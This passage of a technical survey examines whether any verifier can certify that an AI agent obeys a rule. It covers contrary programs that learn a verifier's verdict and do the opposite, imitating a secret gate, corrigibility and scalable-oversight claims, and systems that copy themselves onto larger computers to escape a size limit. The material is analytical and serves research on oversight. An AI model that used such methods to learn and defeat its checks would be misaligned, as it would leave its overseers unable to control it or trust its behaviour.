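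An agent with a gigabyte of memory cannot run a verifier that needs a terabyte. (A verifier that is always right needs at least roughly as much memory as the agents it checks anyway.) But making the verifier larger than the agent is not enough to stop the agent from consulting it, because the agent could send its program text to the verifier over a network and get back a one-word verdict.

The endless regress of supervisors that Gumbau Mezquita describes doesn't prevent a large verifier from judging smaller agents correctly.

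Another option is to keep the gate's workings secret. Moser and colleagues hold that this does not escape their theorem, and they are right about the theorem, because it covers every program, including those that contain a copy of the gate by chance. But secrecy makes such a program much harder to write deliberately. This protection may weaken if a developer can submit many versions and see which ones pass, since an imitation of the gate is good enough if it gives the same verdict as the gate on the contrary program.

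Neither secrecy nor size affects a switching program that has unlimited memory, since it never consults the verifier.

### Verdicts that depend on chance

The proof of Theorem 2 needs a deterministic module because the observer and the robot ask the module the same question separately. If it flipped a fresh coin each time, they might get different outputs. The coin-flipping checker in Pérez-Acle's demonstration failed every time because the experiments used reproducible random numbers, so a program could obtain the same flip as the test. With fresh flips, the checker would be right about half the time, no better than guessing.

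Randomness cannot make a gate reliable on every program. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that always finishes and errs with probability at most 1/3 on each case. Since every run ends, only finitely many sequences of coin flips matter. A computer could try them all, calculate which verdict is more likely and output that one. This would be a deterministic gate that is always right, which is impossible.

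This calculation can be extremely long, because a gate that flips 100 coins has 2^100 possible sequences of results. A contrary program can instead run the gate many times and use its most common answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan use repeated runs in this way against a system that only has to be calibrated. This means that if the system outputs "halts" with a positive probability p, the program it is judging must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and the same applies to "does not halt". Their program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text to estimate whether it outputs "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops, and otherwise it stops. Any positive p would violate the calibration condition, so a calibrated system that always finishes must abstain every time, even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

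Randomness can remove the contradiction if the answers don't have to be informative. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, which can be asked whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability equals p.

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that one half is the only probability that works.

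Such an oracle would be of little use as a verifier, because its answer doesn't show what the machine will do on any particular occasion. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that reflective oracles are not computable, although a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the answers of one.

### How the two kinds of proof compare

| | Switching programs | Contrary programs |
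|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | A simulator for an arbitrary machine M | The verifier, or some way to learn its verdict |
| Memory and time | No fixed limit | About what the verifier uses, or almost none if the agent is told the verdict |
| Which verifiers fail | Every algorithm, even one the agent cannot reach | Anything the agent can consult, even if it is not an algorithm |
| Which agents cause the failure | One family of agents for all verifiers | A different agent for each verifier |
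| If the verifier may abstain | No method confirms every compliant agent and no others | Each sound checker misses a particular compliant agent |
| What blocks the proof | A limit on the agent's memory or running time | Keeping the verdict from the agent |

The program that searches a rulebook for evidence about itself is an exception to the second row, because its search never ends and the numbers it tests keep growing.

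The two kinds of proof cover different agents. A robot with a small fixed memory can wait for a verdict and then misbehave, even though it cannot carry out the unlimited simulation that a switching program needs. An agent with unlimited memory can contain a switching program even on an isolated computer, where it cannot consult its verifier. Neither kind of proof rules out an always-correct verifier for robots with limited memory if the verifier has far more computing power than the robots and they cannot learn its verdicts.

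## Finite memory, time limits and the cost of certainty

Switching programs need unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A common and correct objection to the impossibility proofs is therefore that halting is decidable for every computer anybody will ever build. Proving this takes only a few lines, but the method the proof supplies is far too slow for all but the smallest machines. This raises the question of whether a faster method could be just as reliable.

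### Why a finite machine halts or repeats itself

Suppose a deterministic machine has m bits of state, counting everything that can affect its next step, and receives no input while it runs. The machine has 2^m possible configurations, and each one determines the next.

Suppose the machine runs for 2^m steps without halting. Counting the starting configuration, it has been through 2^m + 1 configurations. Only 2^m distinct configurations exist, so at least one has repeated. Whatever followed the first visit also follows the second, so the machine loops forever. A machine that has not halted within 2^m steps therefore never will.

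A machine with three bits, for example, has eight configurations. If it counts upwards from 000, it reaches 111 after seven steps. If it doesn't halt there, its eighth step must return it to a configuration it has already visited.

This gives a decider for halting: run the machine for 2^m steps and see whether it stops. The same test determines whether the machine ever performs a forbidden act. The decider needs m bits to hold a copy of the machine's state and about m more to count the steps, so a computer with a little over twice the memory is enough. Time is the real obstacle, as these figures for a computer that simulates a billion steps a second show:

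| Bits of state | Steps before the machine must have halted or repeated | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 64 | about 2 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 80 | about 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^73 years |

Three hundred bits hold fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, yet no physical computer could finish the test for a machine with that much memory. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, is roughly the shortest meaningful interval in current physics. A computer that had taken one step every Planck time since the Big Bang would have taken only about 10^61 steps. For a machine with a gigabyte of memory, the number of configurations has about 2.4 billion digits.

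The limit of 2^m steps is a worst case. Many machines halt or start to repeat almost at once, and a reader can often see from the code which will happen. Suppose instead that the kitchen vacuum simulates a machine that tries every 300-bit key of a cipher and halts if one of them decrypts a given message to a given text. The machine needs only a small, fixed memory, so whether the vacuum could ever leave the kitchen is decidable. But if the cipher is strong, nobody knows how to find out much faster than by trying the keys.

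### What changes when the machine takes input

An agent receives input, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. If the vacuum's memory returns to an earlier configuration, the vacuum may still do something new, because its bump sensor may give a different reading.

We can repair the argument if any reading may follow any other. Take a run in which the vacuum eventually gives the command to cross the doorway, and suppose its memory is in the same configuration in cycles 200 and 900. If we cut the 700 cycles in between, the remaining readings still lead to the same command. We can keep cutting this way until no configuration occurs twice, which leaves at most 2^m cycles. So if the vacuum can give the command at all, some series of readings makes it do so within 2^m cycles.

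A verifier can therefore draw a graph of the configurations, with an arrow for each possible reading, and search it for a path to the forbidden act. It can also use the graph to check duties that have no deadline, because an agent can neglect a request forever only if the graph contains a loop along which the request stays unanswered.

Pérez-Acle used such methods to classify all 2,744 three-state models of a simple kind. Of these, 1,850 satisfy the prohibition, 1,452 satisfy the confidentiality rule and 392 satisfy the duty to answer. The maps grow as fast as the step counts in the table, so the method is practical only for small systems or simplified models of large ones.

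The map must also include any storage the agent can use outside its own memory. A software agent that can write files and read them back can use them as a Turing machine uses its tape. Even with only a few bits of working memory, it can then carry out a very long computation.

A verifier could ignore the files and assume that a read might return anything. It would never approve an agent that can break the rule, but it would reject some agents that would break the rule only if they read something their files could never contain. To get the exact answer, it has to count the files as part of m.

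### A time limit makes every rule decidable, at a price

Most owners need to know what their machine will do up to the time they switch it off, not what it would do after 2^300 steps. A machine running at a billion steps a second for ten years takes about 3 × 10^17 steps. Pérez-Acle asks how such a limit affects the problem of checking programs.

All three rules that Pérez-Acle studies become decidable with a limit of T steps. A checker can determine whether a program opens the safe within T steps by simulating one run. It can compare the reports the program has published by step T for two values of a secret by simulating two runs. It can determine whether the program answers each of N requests within T steps by simulating N runs.

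The time limit changes the original rules slightly. A program that opens the safe at step T + 1 still passes the test, so the test offers protection only if something stops the program at step T.

The checker just described does as much work as the program it checks. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, even one that reads the program's code, can always be right and always be much faster. The proof again uses a program that runs its checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, this time with a time limit.

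Let D be a checker that always correctly determines whether a program opens the safe within T steps. The program d_T runs D on d_T's own text and the number T. d_T opens the safe if D outputs "permitted" and otherwise stops without opening it.

Suppose D takes t steps to reach this verdict, and d_T needs c of its own steps to simulate each step of D. Then d_T has the verdict after about c × t steps. If any time is left before step T, d_T does the opposite of what D predicted, so D is wrong. Since D is always right, no time can be left, so t is at least about T/c.

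With a limit of a billion steps and c equal to 10, D must run for about 100 million steps on d_T. The theorem rules out a checker whose advantage keeps growing as the limit rises, but not one that is faster by some fixed factor, because c depends on the programming language and on D.

The hard programs are also short. The text of d_T consists of a fixed part and the number T, which takes about 40 bits if T is a trillion. Doubling the limit adds one bit to the program and doubles the work D must do. Therefore, no always-correct checker can run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

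The other two rules have programs of the same kind. The program for confidentiality publishes the secret if D predicts that it will comply, and otherwise publishes nothing. The program for the duty to answer runs forever if D predicts that it will comply, and otherwise answers.

Perhaps somebody else could do the slow work and give the checker short evidence that it could verify quickly. Pérez-Acle leaves open whether such evidence exists for every program. If it did, every problem solvable in exponential time would have answers that are quick to check, and nobody knows whether that is true.

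### How much time and memory a checker of finite programs needs

A program with m bits of state that has not opened the safe within 2^m steps never will, so forbidding it from ever opening the safe is the same as forbidding it from doing so within 2^m steps. Pérez-Acle sets T to 2^m in the theorem and concludes that a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program whose text is only a small multiple of m bits long.

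This supports the claim that finite does not mean feasible, but the theorem covers only checkers that must be right about every program, including those that use more than m bits. The program that makes such a checker run so long contains a copy of the checker, which may itself need far more than m bits. A checker that only had to be right about programs that use at most m bits might never have to handle that program.

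Nobody has shown that this narrower problem takes exponential time. It belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. A proof that it needs exponential time would also prove that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Pérez-Acle's result about memory does cover checkers that only have to be right about m-bit programs. Suppose such a checker uses s bits while it judges the program that does the opposite of the checker's verdict. That program needs s bits to run the checker, plus an overhead that depends on the length of the checker's code. If the total were m bits or fewer, the program would be one that the checker has to judge correctly, and the checker would be wrong about it. So s must be greater than m minus the overhead.

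For example, if a checker has a short program and is always right about agents with a gigabyte of memory, it needs nearly a gigabyte itself. For machines without input, the method of counting to 2^m works with a little over twice the agent's memory. The memory needed is therefore known to within a factor of about two, but the time needed remains uncertain.

### Checking in advance or running in a sandbox

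A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Running a program for T steps in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation takes about T steps of work. An always-correct check in advance can also take about T steps, so Pérez-Acle concludes that in the worst case it cannot be faster than the sandbox by more than a constant factor. A check that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

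This argument supports using sandboxes, but it doesn't rule out checking programs first. A checker can quickly approve a program whose text contains no instruction for opening the safe, and send the programs it can't settle to the sandbox. The comparison is also limited to a single run on a known input. If a program will run a million times on different inputs, one successful analysis of its code can cover all of them, while a sandbox has to supervise every run.

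### Oversight with and without a time horizon

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also compares verification over unlimited and limited periods. Nayebi calls an agent corrigible if it shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with its off switch, builds only successors that behave in the same way, and otherwise does its task. Nayebi proposes values that would make an agent corrigible, but an attacker might overwrite them, so Nayebi also considers whether anyone could verify an arbitrary agent after such an attack.

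No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of violating corrigibility over an unlimited period. The proof uses the short switching program.

Nayebi then extends the result to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. These methods include amplification, in which AI assistants help a person by answering smaller parts of a hard question, and debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Nayebi treats the records that such a method produces as an oracle and concludes that no method of limited power can certify that an agent will be safe forever.

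The proof supports a narrower claim, which covers only agents that can consult the same oracle as the overseer. It relies on a result that Nayebi credits to the logician Emil Post, that machines with a given oracle cannot decide halting for machines with the same oracle. If only the overseer has an oracle, the conclusion can fail, since an oracle for ordinary halting is enough to determine whether ordinary programs obey a rule such as "never open the safe".

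This gap does not affect amplification or debate as Nayebi describes them. A computer can check their records in finite time, so an oracle made of such records adds nothing to what a computer can do. The plain halting argument therefore covers them without the extension.

(The paper also states where its set of unsafe agents belongs in a standard ranking of undecidable problems. The calculation in its appendix applies to the safe agents instead. This doesn't affect the undecidability.)

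### Estimating safety from sample runs

Nayebi makes the much more hopeful claim that, for a limited number of steps H, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an agent and its environment are safe, with only a small chance of error. The pair is safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. H must be at most polynomial in the length of the pair's description.

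The algorithm in the appendix simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and estimates how often a violation occurs. It outputs "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4.

This doesn't match the definition. An agent that violates the rule in one run out of eight is unsafe, since its probability of a violation is not zero. But with enough samples, the estimate will be close to 1/8, and the algorithm will almost certainly output "safe".

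Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a probability can be positive but far too small to detect. For example, suppose an agent flips a coin to set each of the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula, then performs the forbidden act if the formula comes out true. If the formula is short, this takes only a few hundred steps. The probability of a violation is zero if no choice of values makes the formula true. If exactly one choice does, the probability is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, and no realistic number of test runs would reveal it.

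An algorithm that did what the paper claims could therefore determine whether any formula can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem, and every problem whose solutions are quick to check reduces to it. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast randomised algorithm for satisfiability exists. A sampling argument of this kind doesn't provide one, so the claim as stated is unproved and probably false.

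Sampling can distinguish agents that never violate the rule from agents that violate it with at least some chosen probability, provided that either verdict is acceptable for agents in between. If an agent has at least a 1 in 100 chance of violating the rule in each run, 300 independent runs will reveal a violation with a probability of about 95%. For a chance of 1 in a million, the same confidence requires about three million runs. Each run takes up to H steps, and adding noise for privacy increases the number of runs needed.

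This weaker claim is consistent with Pérez-Acle's theorem. The sampler simulates every run in full, so its running time grows in proportion to H. It finishes in polynomial time only because H is short compared with the agent's description. By contrast, Pérez-Acle's limit T can be enormous even though it is quick to write down.

Nayebi also claims that the check reveals only its verdict, so a developer need not disclose a model's weights. In the appendix, however, the verifier runs the whole test without any messages from the developer, so it must already have the agent, or at least some way of running it.

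### Building only systems that halt

A designer can avoid arbitrary programs altogether. In a 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI systems from operations proved to be aligned, and argued that every such system should be guaranteed to halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the proposal further and assumes that a judge already exists, meaning a program that correctly determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

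A simple neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other short operations. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can in principle check it completely by running it on all 2^L inputs and submitting each output to the judge. This is impractical even for black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 2^4,096 possible versions. Melo and colleagues suggest reducing the computation for some networks by dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a linear formula, then examining the regions instead of the individual inputs. They also suggest putting the judge after the network, where it can replace any unacceptable output with a harmless one.

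The guarantee may not hold when an agent calls a language model in a loop. The model's operator can stop each answer after a fixed number of tokens, but there may be no limit on the number of calls. The judge's approval of individual answers doesn't establish that the agent will ever finish or that its actions taken together are acceptable.

Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, and to stay there whatever input it receives. A counter that covers the entire run could enforce this. The agent could also have a small group of final states that it moves between but never leaves. They suggest about 32 such states, so that specialists could examine each one.

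Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but halting alone is not enough. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that halts on every input n, outputting 1 if a machine M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. Whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether M halts. The proposal by Melo and colleagues works because the inputs have a fixed length and the whole run has a fixed limit, which leaves only finitely many cases.

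The limit must also apply across restarts. If an operator stops an agent after a million steps and restarts it with its notes intact, the two runs are one longer run, so a counter that resets at each restart doesn't limit the total number of steps.

Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds anything it could gain. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system maximises that reward and if stopping ends the penalty. They set out to determine whether a system pursues the objective its designers gave it, and the first condition assumes that it does. A counter that cuts off the program doesn't depend on the program's objective.

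Another difficulty is how small the limit must be. One recommendation is to use a tractable number such as 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps take 38 million years. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second could finish in two weeks, but only if it can split the work into parts that run in parallel. It can do this well when exploring many separate cases, but usually not when following one long run.

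The published paper acknowledges that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned, and that checking it may still be impractical. A robot can do a lot of harm before its counter runs out. Halting is useful because it turns a question that no algorithm can answer in general into a finite one, which the designer can try to make small enough to answer.

### Whether checking one finite system is enough

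Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. This argument relies on the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about statements that are true in every finite structure.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a list of requests and answers with a record of which answer belongs to which request. A first-order sentence describes such a structure using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object", as in "every request has an answer". Anyone can check whether a sentence is true in a given finite structure by going through the objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can confirm all the sentences that are true in every finite structure without also confirming some that are not.

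The proof turns the run of a machine into a table. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a table with one row for each moment and one column for each tape square. According to the sentence:

- the top row shows M's starting configuration;
- each later row follows from the row above by M's instructions;
- some row shows M in a halting state.

If M halts after 1,050 steps, a table with 1,051 rows and 1,051 columns can hold the whole run, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M never halts, no finite table fits the description, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures could therefore detect every M that never halts, and no algorithm can do that.

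Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier can check any one finite hardware configuration, but no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an artificial general intelligence needs this wider guarantee because it may modify itself into any finite configuration.

This doesn't refute Melo and colleagues' proposal to build a particular system with a known size limit and check that system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this problem is decidable. If the system can rewrite itself but can never use more than m bits, it has only finitely many possible versions, and the verifier can include them all in its map. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if there is no fixed limit on size, for instance because the system can copy itself onto ever larger computers. Such a system has escaped the limit on which the proposal depends, so the reply is best understood as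 a warning that the limit must hold even if the system tries to get round it.

Even without a fixed limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. It does not rule out a proof that one design is safe at every size. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that a filter always blocks the command to cross the doorway, however much memory the vacuum has.

Gumbau Mezquita has a better objection, which is about the amount of computation required. Chess has about 10^44 positions, so a computer could in principle work backwards from the final positions and find the best move in every position. At a billion positions a second, this would take more than 10^27 years. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking a finite AI system can be similarly hard, because some safety specifications lead to problems that are among the hardest in PSPACE.

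It then claims that, if P and PSPACE are different, every method for the worst cases must take exponential time, which is too strong. (P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.) That assumption would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and a method's running time can grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. This kind of hardness also describes how the work grows over a whole family of systems, so it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check. An engineer who can choose the design can look for one that is easy to check, such as a controller with few states or a large system in which a small filter enforces the rule.

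## How often hard cases arise among actual programs

No single method gives the right answer for every program, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. How often programs are hard to check depends mostly on where they came from.

### Agents that search for a counterexample

The vacuum cleaner leaves the kitchen if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, according to Pérez-Acle, so nobody could certify that it would always stay there. Its owner might accept a time-limited guarantee, though. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, and a vacuum that checks a billion even numbers a second would stay in the kitchen for the roughly 63 years it takes to get that far.

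A weaker version of the conjecture has been proved. It replaces the two primes with any two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (A prime has one, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two such numbers. Lean confirmed the proof. So a vacuum that leaves the kitchen only if it finds a counterexample to this weaker statement will never leave.

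The Riemann hypothesis is a more famous example. It is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, so it isn't obvious how a program could test it by going through whole numbers. But in 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n above 1 satisfies this inequality:

```
sum of the divisors of n  <  H + e^H × ln(H)

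where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n
```

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A vacuum could check n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and leave the kitchen if the inequality ever failed.

Nobody knew whether this vacuum was safe until 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Sutherland found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Together with Lagarias's theorem, the proof establishes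 that the vacuum will never leave the kitchen.

The vacuum was just as safe before the proof, but nobody knew it. Halting remains undecidable in general, because the proof settles only this program and others that depend on the same question. The vacuum's search would fit on one page, which shows that a program's length is a poor guide to the work needed to verify it.

The Lean proof is only about the zeta function. For a computer to check the whole argument about the vacuum, somebody would also have to supply a formal proof of Lagarias's theorem and prove that the vacuum's code tests the inequality correctly. The code needs its own proof because a rounding error at n = 12 could send the vacuum out of the kitchen even though the inequality holds there.

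This kind of agent works only with conjectures whose counterexamples a program can recognise. Pérez-Acle also suggests the Collatz conjecture, which doesn't quite fit. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. If some number's sequence grew forever, the conjecture would be false, but an agent following the sequence would never find this out and so would never misbehave.

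Testing reveals little about such agents. Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach search for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without breaking the rule. A control program searched for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught it breaking the rule at step 1,001.

### Two million random programs

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a short test goes wrong on programs that nobody designed to defeat it. The programs ran on a simple machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers. Its instructions can change, copy and compare the numbers, jump to another line, publish a value, return an answer or perform the forbidden act. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions.

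Pérez-Acle labelled a program with the right answer only if there was conclusive evidence for it, for example that the program halted, returned to an earlier configuration or contained no forbidden instruction. The counts of each test's mistakes excluded unlabelled programs.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not yet performed the forbidden act. Longer programs were harder to test. At 4 instructions, an 8-step test missed no unsafe programs, but at 24 instructions it missed almost a third:

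| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | none |

Most unsafe programs broke the rule almost at once. The median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every program length, and the latest in the sample came at step 123. Longer programs tended to take more steps to break the rule. Among unsafe programs with 4 instructions, 99% had broken it by step 3, but among those with 24 instructions, it took until step 21 to reach 99%. A test that runs for any fixed number of steps will therefore start to miss violations once programs are long enough.

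In another experiment, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use only two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program violated the prohibition by step 6. Pérez-Acle also tried methods that return a verdict only when the evidence is conclusive. They returned a verdict on whether the program violates the prohibition for 98.2% of the programs, and every verdict was correct.

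Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical". That fairly describes these samples, but random programs are a poor model of agents, and Pérez-Acle warns that choosing programs differently would give different rates.

People write programs that wait on purpose. If a backup tool deletes old files every 30 days on a machine running a billion steps a second, it can't delete the wrong file until about 2.6 × 10^15 steps have passed. Almost no random program of 24 instructions waits that long before acting. Agents also respond to their surroundings, whereas the safety test ran each program on a single fixed input. An assistant that misbehaves only after reading a certain email would pass such a test unless the tester sent that email.

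The 128-step test's perfect record applies only to programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish, and the unresolved programs may include the hardest cases.

### An error that longer tests do not remove

Pérez-Acle also tested the same programs against the confidentiality rule by comparing each program's reports for the two secrets after a fixed number of steps. From 128 steps on, this test no longer permitted any program that leaks, but it still rejected some compliant programs, no matter how long it ran.

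Suppose a program publishes the number 7 every three steps if the secret is 0 and every four steps if the secret is 1. Both reports are the same endless list of sevens, so the program complies. But after 1,200 steps, one report has 400 entries and the other has 300, so the test rejects the program. The gap grows the longer the program runs.

Pérez-Acle found that this accounts for all the persistent errors. The 1,024-step test wrongly rejected 5,433 of the random programs, and the 4,096-step test rejected 5,434. These programs all publish the same repeating sequence forever in both runs, but at different speeds. The test made no mistakes on the 305,340 compliant programs whose two runs both halted in time. The error affects only 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. In the exhaustive experiment, the 1,024-step test wrongly rejected 918 programs for the same reason.

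A tester could instead compare only as many entries as both reports contain. This would clear the program that publishes sevens, but it would also clear a program that leaks the secret by ending its report after ten entries if the secret is 1 and continuing forever if it is 0.

Whether the original test is wrong to reject such a program depends on whether observers can time its output. Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing, but anyone with a clock could work out the secret from how fast the sevens appear. Someone who wants to protect the secret would probably want the test to reject the program.

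### Almost every Turing machine

Pérez-Acle's random programs have at most 24 instructions. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, considered what happens as programs grow without limit. They proved that a fast algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines of a common type, meaning that the share of n-state programs it can handle approaches 100% as n increases. The algorithm also detects which programs it can handle, so it never gives a wrong answer. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) uses the term "almost decidable" for sets whose undecidability is similarly confined to a negligible part.

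This result holds for a rather trivial reason, so it is less encouraging for verification than it sounds. The machines in the proof start at the left-hand end of their tape. If a machine tries to move further left, it falls off the tape and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting.

To pick a program at random, we fill in each entry of its table at random. Whenever the machine enters a new state, it is equally likely to move left or right. If the number of states n is large, the machine is unlikely to repeat a state early in the run, so at first it follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the end of a one-way infinite tape eventually falls off with probability 1. Almost every large program also falls off, half of them at the first step. The algorithm only has to run a program for at most n steps to see whether it halts or falls off before it repeats a state.

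The result depends heavily on details of the machine that usually don't matter:

- If the tape is endless in both directions, the machine has no edge to fall off and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem still holds. For such machines they proved only that about 13.5% of programs are easy, because their tables contain no instruction to halt.
- If falling off the tape counts as halting, almost all programs halt. If it doesn't count, almost none do.
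- In a language such as C++, far more texts contain syntax errors than not. If a text with an error counts as a program that does nothing, almost every program is trivial.

The 13.5% is the probability, for large n, that no entry in a program's table leads to the halt state. A program has 2n entries, and each avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so all of them avoid it with probability (n/(n + 1))^(2n). This approaches 1/e², or about 0.135, as n grows.

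Hamkins and Miasnikov also showed that any problem about whole numbers can be rewritten to make its hard cases arbitrarily rare without making the problem any easier. We can therefore infer very little about the programs people use from a proof that hard cases are rare among all possible programs.

### Termination provers on C programs

Better evidence comes from testing termination provers on collections of example programs. These tools try to establish whether a program halts on every input. They often look for a quantity that shrinks on each pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of items left in a list. To show that a program can run forever, they may look for a set of states that the program can enter and need never leave.

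The annual Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, compares such tools. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report the latest results. The termination category had 2,146 tasks, each with a C program, and a tool could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory on each. According to the results page of SV-COMP (2026), 1,346 of the programs always halt and 800 can run forever. The three best tools did as follows:

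| Tool | Solved | Right, but evidence not confirmed | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

When these tools fail, they mostly give no answer, which is safer than giving a wrong one. The only wrong verdict in the table is a false alarm about a program that does halt. The scoring encourages this caution, because a correct verdict earns one or two points, while a false alarm loses 16 and wrongly reporting that a program always halts loses 32.

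These figures probably make termination look easier than it is. When a tool reports that a program can run forever, it must provide evidence that others can confirm, but the 2026 rules did not require confirmed evidence for reports that a program always halts. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) describes PROTON as falling back on "high-confidence" checks of termination, so some of its correct answers may be good guesses rather than proofs.

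The organisers also need to know the right answer to each task, so the collection leaves out programs that nobody has settled. Teams can see how their tools perform during a training phase and fix them before the final run, which may also raise the scores.

The success rate also depends on the type of code. On a separate set of 215 tasks based on Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 possible points, while PROTON, the winner of the main category, scored 37.

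### Language models as termination predictors

Sultan and colleagues gave the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition to five language models. Each model had to classify each program as always halting, able to run forever, or unknown. If a model predicted that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless run in a format that a separate tool could check.

The researchers collected 20 answers from each model for every program. In one version of the test, they drew ten of them and accepted a verdict only if all the verdicts agreed. Under the competition's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 3,520 points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 3,448, which would have put them second and third behind PROTON. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, got 546, and its score was −5,145 when the researchers used single answers.

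GPT-5 was very accurate even with single answers. Its F1 score was 0.98 for programs that halt and 0.97 for programs that can run forever. F1 combines the share of programs of a given type that a model finds with how often it is right when it reports that type, and a perfect score is 1.

The models were much worse at providing evidence. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program can run forever, the checking tool accepted its description of an endless run only 41% of the time. Most of the failed descriptions were in the right format, but the tool rejected their content.

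The models did better with a simpler kind of evidence. Sultan and colleagues asked some of them for the exact condition on the inputs that makes a program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right on the first attempt for 87% of 40 short programs and 77% of 40 others that involve products and squares. Most of its mistakes came from overlooking a check before the loop or describing only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

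All the models scored worse on longer programs. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once, and it made almost none on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

Sultan and colleagues also mention a 2025 test in which two of the same models, CWM and Qwen3, did well on simpler programs translated into Python. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so current models would probably do better still. The competition's tasks are public, so the models could have memorised answers, but renaming functions and variables did not affect the results.

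This is consistent with the halting theorem, since the models sometimes make mistakes or answer that they don't know. More importantly, Sultan and colleagues did not test programs rewritten to mislead a model. An unsupported prediction is useful for finding bugs, but it is a weak reason to trust a program whose author wants it to pass.

### Programs written to be hard to check

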